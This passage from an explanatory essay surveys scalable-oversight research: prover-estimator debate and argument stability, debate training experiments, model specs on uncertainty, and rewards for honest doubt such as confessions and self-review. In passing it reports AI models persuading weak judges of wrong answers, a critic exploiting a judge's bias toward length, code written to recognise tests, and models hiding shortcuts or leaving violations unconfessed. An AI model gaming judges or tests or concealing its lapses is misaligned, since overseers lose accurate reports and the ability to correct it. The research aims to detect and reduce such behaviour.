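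Both guarantees hold only on average. A prover may still get away with a particular wrong answer, but a policy of giving wrong answers earns less than answering honestly.

### Stability and the arguments it excludes

An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, and the errors can be related in any way. The argument is ρ-stable if

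P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

for every ε. A small ρ means a robust argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that most studies of a drug find that it works. If two-thirds of the studies are favourable, the majority changes only if a quarter of those are wrong, so ρ = 4. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a field where 50 of 99 studies are favourable, so one bad study reverses the result. A chain in which every step is necessary is even more fragile.

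| Argument | ρ | Largest doubt about the conclusion if each subclaim is 1% doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, two-thirds of studies favourable | 4 | 4% |
| Majority vote, 50 of 99 studies favourable | 50 | 50% |
| Chain of 100 necessary steps | 100 | 100% |

The method rejects some correct arguments because of this fragility. Suppose the 100-step chain is sound, but a dishonest estimator gives each step 99% and the whole argument 0%. The honest prover can pick any step and correctly say that 99% is too low, but it wins only 0.01 points. With ρ = 4 and one round of splitting, a correct and stable argument should earn at least 1/4² = 0.0625, far more than the sound chain earns. The sound chain does earn more than the flawed one, which averages zero, but an overseer would need on the order of 100 debates to notice the difference, about as many as there are steps to check.

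Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that sound but fragile arguments will be rejected, because a method that can't tell them from flawed ones has to reject both to be safe. The prover needs only one stable way to argue for its answer, so it can look for independent lines of evidence instead of one long chain. But a mathematical proof usually needs all its steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a future system might require proofs in Lean for mathematical claims and use debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

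Designers could set the rules for a larger ρ, but training needs roughly ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal, where d is the number of rounds of splitting. For three rounds, that is 64 debates when ρ = 4 and a million when ρ = 100.

### The error in the first version

The main theorem of the first version was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning how likely a subclaim is to be true if certain others are. The corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. These can be very different. In the 100-step argument, the last step has a 99% chance of being true on its own but no chance if the other 99 are true. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are now co-authors of the paper.

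In October 2026 the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a method that needs no probability estimates. After the prover splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true, the critic can show that the argument is too fragile, in which case the prover loses immediately. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with odds that depend only on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues there.

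If the conclusion about the drug is false, at least a quarter of the favourable studies must be wrong, so picking one at random finds an error at least 25% of the time. Ten independent debates would catch the prover at least 94% of the time, whereas ten random picks from a 100-step chain with one flaw would find it less than 10% of the time. Li and colleagues also guarantee that honest play is each side's best strategy on every individual question, while the earlier method guarantees this only on average.

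Li and colleagues then prove a limit on any such method that learns about the steps only by asking for human judgements, without access to the reasoning behind them. For the 100-step chain, a checker needs at least 80 judgements to be right at least 90% of the time, whether or not the argument contains a flaw. Careful rules of debate therefore can't do much better than checking steps at random. The total includes any judgements the critic seeks, so the limit might not hold for a critic that can spot the flaw some other way. They leave open whether a better method could use such knowledge.

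### Objections and replies

Barnes responded to the first version in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, praising the technical work but arguing that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In later comments, Barnes pointed out that the definition of stability rules out any argument whose errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step, and that the method doesn't solve the examples from 2020. The original problem was how to tell sound long arguments from obfuscated ones, and a judge could always avoid being misled by ignoring both.

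Irving agreed with Barnes's first comment, and the post acknowledges that the theory doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. The corrected definition is somewhat less strict, since a four-step chain is as stable as the two-thirds majority, but it still excludes long chains.

The disagreement is therefore about how often hard questions have robust answers. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in 2020 may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved in 2025 that enough independent evidence makes a stable argument possible, though their proof used the original definition. They also pointed out that someone has to know the evidence is independent. For example, ten studies that share a faulty measuring device provide only one independent line of evidence.

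The estimator's strategy may also be expensive. In the corrected proof, the limit on its size grows in proportion to

q × 2³𐞥,

where q is the number of subclaims in each round. Every added subclaim makes this more than eight times as large, and the limit for ten subclaims is about 84 million times the limit for two. The cost rises so fast because the estimator has to give a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. This conflicts with the need for stability, because a robust argument often relies on many pieces of evidence at once. These figures are upper limits from a proof, and a trained model might manage with much less. However, the procedure that the proof uses to construct the estimator requires the right answers, so nobody can run it in practice. It shows that a good estimator exists but leaves training to find it.

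Another commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes the two have the same knowledge, for example because they are copies of one model. If the prover is much stronger, the guarantee fails. In the 100-step example, such a prover could pick the false step, say that 99% is too high and gain 0.99 points.

### Tests so far

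In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and questions about long passages of text. They trained the estimator to minimise its Brier score and updated the prover less often so that the estimator could adapt to it.

The training failed. The smallest model's estimates were right only about 60% of the time, with no clear improvement. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage, and the prover's subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou conclude that ordinary training may not find a strategy that is optimal in theory, but they don't think this refutes the method. They blame the structure of the training more than the size of the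 models. The experiment can't really separate these explanations, since the 8-billion-parameter model alone took four days to train for 120 rounds. They also kept the debates short and didn't plant any hidden flaws, so they never tested the method on the problem it was designed for.

Ordinary debate has done better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the judge of wrong answers, and its accuracy fell after an early peak. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the right answers.

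The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its objections grew longer and it won on almost every problem, apparently because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words solved this but left less room for careful explanation. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on code, logic and maths and found that it improved on one-sided advice only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

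None of these experiments shows what happens when neither side can find the flaw. The maths problems in the study by Kenton and colleagues have short answers, and a critic can often expose a wrong one by solving the problem again. In the 2025 discussion, Irving said that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and called for new datasets designed to test for them. Barnes wanted future tests to check whether debate reaches the right answer with very high reliability, not just whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

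## What do developers ask for, and how can training reward honest doubt?

Developers can ask a model to report its doubts, although it can't point to a flaw it can't find. OpenAI and Anthropic both make this request in public documents that describe how their models should behave. A written rule doesn't produce the behaviour by itself, so researchers have also looked for training rewards that are higher for honest doubt than for bluffing.

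### What the written rules say

OpenAI released the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and organised it around five values, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One value, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In a new section on human oversight, OpenAI asks the model to make errors and risks visible, as the German news site KIberblick reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). OpenAI had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

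In principle, these requirements cover doubtful steps, since an unchecked inference is both an uncertainty and a risk. But they don't specifically mention steps, so a model could satisfy them with one caveat at the end.

The first draft of the Spec, from May 2024, told the model to "express uncertainty or hedge its final answers" when a question was beyond its abilities. It ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By that ranking, answering "4, but I have not checked that 2047 is prime" to the divisor problem is worse than giving no answer, although the flag would let a reader find the mistake in a minute.

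The current Spec gives a better reason to flag steps. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that tells the model to consider "how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences" or a chance to think again. Someone about to rely on the answer 4 would probably want to know that step 3 was a guess.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasizes character more than rules. The January 2026 version says Claude should be "calibrated and transparent about its own confidence and reasoning". Its list of good professional habits includes honesty about what you did and didn't do, "your confidence in your conclusions, and any mistakes you made". Confidence in conclusions concerns the final verdict, while honesty about what you didn't do is closer to a step-level flag such as "I have not checked 2047". The constitution also says that Claude's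 reasoning should be continuous with its final response, which would rule out leaving a serious doubt only in the trace. These passages still leave Claude to decide whether to mark a step or qualify the answer.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and specific instructions can work against it. For First Proof's second round, OpenAI's prompt told ChatGPT 5.5 Pro not to return until it had a complete proof.

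### Adding a penalty for false confidence

The simplest reward for honest doubt applies to the final confidence score. Ordinary training on questions with known answers gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier penalty:

reward = y − (c − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The Brier penalty makes it best to state confidence honestly, and the point for a right answer keeps the model from gaining by giving an answer it knows to be false and disowning it.

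Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way and compared it with one rewarded only for right answers. The first model had a calibration error of 0.03 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, while the second had 0.37. On maths problems, the calibration errors were 0.10 and 0.26, respectively. The two models were about equally accurate.

Later results with the same reward are less impressive. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) used the reward to train three small models and compared ways of stating confidence. In one version, the model gave a single score for its answer. In another, it listed every plausible answer with its probability and chose the most probable one. For the divisor problem, it might write "4: 60%, 8: 30%, none of the above: 10%". The model lost a point if the probabilities didn't add up to 100%.

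The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions and on questions with open answers. Lower is better in every column.

| How the model stated confidence | Brier score, multiple choice | Calibration error, multiple choice | Brier score, open answers | Calibration error, open answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score, before training | 0.426 | 0.425 | 0.609 | 0.630 |
| One score, after training | 0.340 | 0.318 | 0.289 | 0.254 |
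| List of answers, before training | 0.247 | 0.202 | 0.333 | 0.331 |
| List of answers, after training | 0.228 | 0.180 | 0.189 | 0.093 |

Accuracy again stayed within a percentage point of what ordinary training achieved. But after training, the single scores were still worse than giving every answer the same score. The model got 56.9% of the multiple-choice questions right, and writing "56.9%" beside every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.245. The same approach would have scored 0.222 on the open questions. The lists beat a constant score on both kinds of question, but only narrowly on multiple choice.

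Even when a reward makes honesty the best strategy, training may not produce that strategy. On the multiple-choice questions, asking for a list without any training worked better than training the single score. Wang and colleagues suggest that it is hard for a model to learn to reason well about its own confidence through trial and error alone, and that having to consider the alternatives gives it a better start.

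A list also gives an overseer more information than a single number. A reader who sees 8 listed as the main rival to 4 can ask what would make the answer 8, and the obvious possibility is another prime factor. Still, the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, not on the reasoning, so the flawed solution with 2047 = 3 × 683 and the correct answer 8 would earn the full point if it stated 100% confidence.

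### A proof that includes its own review

Proofs need a different reward because they usually have no final answer to compare with a key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one. The model writes a proof and then reviews it, and part of its reward depends on how accurate the review is.

DeepSeek built the system in four steps:

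1. Experts scored a sample of AI-written proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw got 0.
2. The company trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and predict the experts' score.
3. The verifier could predict the right score for a bad proof while inventing flaws that weren't there. So DeepSeek trained a second checker to read the verifier's criticism and judge whether the alleged flaws were real and justified the score. The verifier then earned its full reward only if its criticism passed this check.
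4. The company trained a proof writer to produce a proof and a review in the verifier's format. The verifier scored the proof, and the second checker judged whether the flaws in the review were real.

Once the second checker's rating of the verifier's criticism counted toward the verifier's reward, the average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted scores as accurately as before. Rewarding the verifier this way directly targets false alarms, which determine whether its flags are worth an overseer's time.

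Leaving aside a condition on format, the proof writer's reward is

0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |r − s|) × m,

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, r is the score the model gives its own proof, and m is the second checker's rating of the review. The table shows what the model earns if m is 1.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model claims the proof is complete | Model gives the verifier's score and names the flaws |
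|---|---|---|
| 1 (complete) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 0 (fatal flaw) | 0 | 0.24 |

The model therefore gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, as long as the verifier catches it. Writing a bad proof just to confess to it is still worse than writing a sound one, because a sound proof gets at least 0.76 even with a worthless review. The model does best if it uses the review to find problems and fixes them before it submits the proof.

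Honesty loses its advantage if the verifier is too weak. Suppose the model has detected a fatal flaw in its proof, and the verifier misses such flaws with probability q and gives the proof full marks. Claiming that the proof is complete scores q on average. Admitting the flaw scores 0.76 when the verifier misses it and 0.24 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.24 + 0.52q. Admitting the flaw therefore scores higher only if q is below one half, which means the verifier must catch most fatal flaws.

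The formula also handles partial doubt badly. Because it penalises the distance between r and s, it doesn't reward honest probabilities. A model that thinks its proof is 60% likely to be complete and 40% likely to have a fatal flaw does best by claiming the proof is complete. In chain B from earlier, where one step is 32% likely to be wrong, the model would gain nothing by mentioning that step, unless the verifier counts a missing justification as a gap in itself.

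This reward is even worse for doubt that the model can't trace to a specific flaw. Suppose a model is 70% sure that a long proof contains a fatal flaw but doesn't know where. If it claims that the proof is complete, it earns an average of 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.07 for the review. If it says only that something must be wrong, a checker that looks for real, specific flaws may give it nothing. So when an argument is obfuscated, this reward can favour claiming that the proof is complete over admitting doubt.

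As the proofs improved, experts found it harder to score them, so DeepSeek automated the scoring. The verifier reviewed each proof many times, and the second checker voted on every alleged flaw. A proof got a low score if enough reviews found flaws that survived the vote, and full marks if none did. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human scoring entirely. But if every review misses a proof's flaws, the proof gets full marks and the next verifier trains on that wrong score.

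The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition where the best human score was 90. For the Putnam, it used a great deal of computation to generate, review and refine its proofs. DeepSeek reports that when the model failed to solve a problem completely, it usually identified the real flaws in its own proof. An overseer wants this kind of doubt, but the evidence comes from few cases because the model left few competition problems unsolved.

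### A separate reward for owning up

Both of these rewards add a score for honesty to the score for the answer. OpenAI separated the two scores in December 2025 in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The model, a version of GPT-5 Thinking, first answers as usual. It is then asked to write a "confession", a report in which it lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, says whether it followed each one, and mentions anything it was unsure about. A judging model scores the report only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

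Suppose a model cheats on a programming task by writing code that recognises the tests. If the code fools the grader, the answer earns full marks, and so does an honest confession. Rewarding both removes the usual reason for hiding the cheating, although it seems odd to reward a cheating model twice. Penalising what a model admits is risky. When Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning, the model mostly learned to stop mentioning its shortcuts.

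Joglekar and colleagues tested the method on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as breaking instructions or exploiting a faulty grader. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure includes cases where the model behaved well and had nothing to confess, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed must be higher. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have hidden or missed 22% of its violations.

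Most of the missed violations seemed to come from confusion rather than deception, as the model often didn't realise it had done anything wrong. This limits how well confessions can reveal mathematical errors. In the divisor problem, a model that knew it had skipped the check on 2047 could say so, but one that firmly believed 2ᵖ − 1 to be prime for every prime p would honestly report no errors.

The experiment was also a small proof of concept, and confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. The judge needs some way to check what the model did, which is easier when the model broke an instruction than when it left a subtle gap in a proof. The separation also has to last, because if a developer later throws out every training example with an embarrassing confession, training will again discourage confessing.

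Confessions and DeepSeek's reviews both come after the work is finished, like a final confidence score, but the model can use them to identify the exact step that is weak. It can therefore point out a doubtful step without interrupting the argument, and it can look back over the whole chain before deciding what to flag.

### Step scores that can't outweigh a wrong answer

A developer can also train a model with scores from a step checker, but a model trained on these scores alone can learn to write fluent nonsense. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, present PROGRS, a method that limits this danger. It bases the reward on right answers and uses an outside checker's doubt about the steps as a small correction. The model doesn't have to state any doubt itself.

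The model writes four or eight solutions to each problem, and a program checks the answers. Each solution then gets an outcome score that shows how it compares with its group. If two of eight solutions are right, the right ones get about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training makes solutions with positive totals more likely and those with negative totals less likely.

A process reward model, which stays fixed during training, also estimates how likely each step is to be right. PROGRS divides the steps into groups of three and gives each group the score

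0.4 × μ + 0.6 × μ × e^(−2σ/μ),

where μ is the average of the three step scores and σ is their standard deviation. It then averages over the groups. Suppose the checker gives the false third step of the divisor solution 0.10 and the other five steps 0.95 each. The plain average is 0.81, but the first group's score falls from 0.67 to 0.39 because of the sudden drop, and the solution ends up with 0.67. A single bad step is therefore harder to hide among good ones.

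Finally, PROGRS subtracts the average step score of the wrong solutions from each wrong solution, while right solutions keep their full step scores. The total is

outcome score + λ × adjusted step score,

where λ sets how much the steps count.

In one example, the model was asked to find the largest possible value of a fraction with four variables. It assumed that all four were equal and answered 3/4, but the right answer is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The reasoning after that assumption was orderly, and the checker scored the solution 0.736. Subtracting 0.643, the average score for wrong solutions to the same problem, leaves an adjusted score of only 0.093. If this solution belonged to the group of eight above and λ were 1, its total without the adjustment would be −0.58 + 0.736 = +0.16, and training would encourage it. With the adjustment, the total is −0.48.

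Rezaei Ravari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with eight solutions per problem. The table shows the percentage of problems it then solved.

| Training reward | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 68.4 | 48.8 | 31.3 |
| Right answers plus unadjusted step scores | 67.8 | 54.0 | 30.8 |
| PROGRS | 74.9 | 59.0 | 35.1 |

Unadjusted step scores slightly lowered accuracy on two of the three tests, while adjusted scores raised it on all three. Other results were mixed. On AIME 2025, training on right answers alone did slightly better, with 12.3% compared with 10.7%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PROGRS reached 81.5% on MATH-500, ahead of both versions trained on right answers alone, but one of those versions scored higher on AMC 2023, with 66% compared with 57%.

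The adjustment is mainly meant to remove the bonus that fluent but wrong solutions would otherwise get, though Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that it also reduces random noise in training. Leaving the right solutions' scores unchanged keeps a wider gap between the scores of right and wrong solutions. When the researchers instead subtracted a single average from all the solutions' scores, with four solutions per problem, accuracy on MATH-500 was 63.8%, compared with 74.1% for PROGRS.

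The method still has two weaknesses. When all the solutions to a problem are wrong, their outcome scores are zero, and training encourages whichever ones the checker scores highest. A right answer with a flawed derivation keeps its full step score, so the method depends on the checker to detect the flaw. The tests measured only final answers, so they don't show whether the derivations became sounder or any confidence scores became better calibrated.

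### What each method needs

The four methods make different demands on the developer, which largely determines where they can work.

| Method | What the developer needs | What the overseer gets | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty | A known answer to each training question | A confidence score, or a list of answers with probabilities | False steps that lead to a right answer |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Expert scores for some proofs, a verifier that catches most fatal flaws and a check on its criticism | A review that names the flaws | Partial doubt, and flaws the model can't locate |
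| Confessions | A judge that can tell whether the report is true | A report on specific lapses and uncertainties | Errors the model doesn't recognise |
| PROGRS | Known answers, and a step checker trained on step labels | A solution with no stated doubt | Flawed derivations that the checker approves |

For school maths and factual questions, the Brier penalty is the easiest to use because it needs only an answer key. For research proofs, only DeepSeek's method and confessions can be used without major changes, and both depend on a judge. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues suggest that PROGRS could use learned evaluators instead of an answer key, but then it too would need a trusted judge.

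Developers could also combine these methods. After each proof, a developer could ask the model for a confession that lists the doubtful steps with a probability for each, then use the Brier rule to score those probabilities on a few steps chosen at random. Unlike DeepSeek's formula, this would give the model a reason to report a 32% doubt, but somebody would have to judge the chosen steps correctly.
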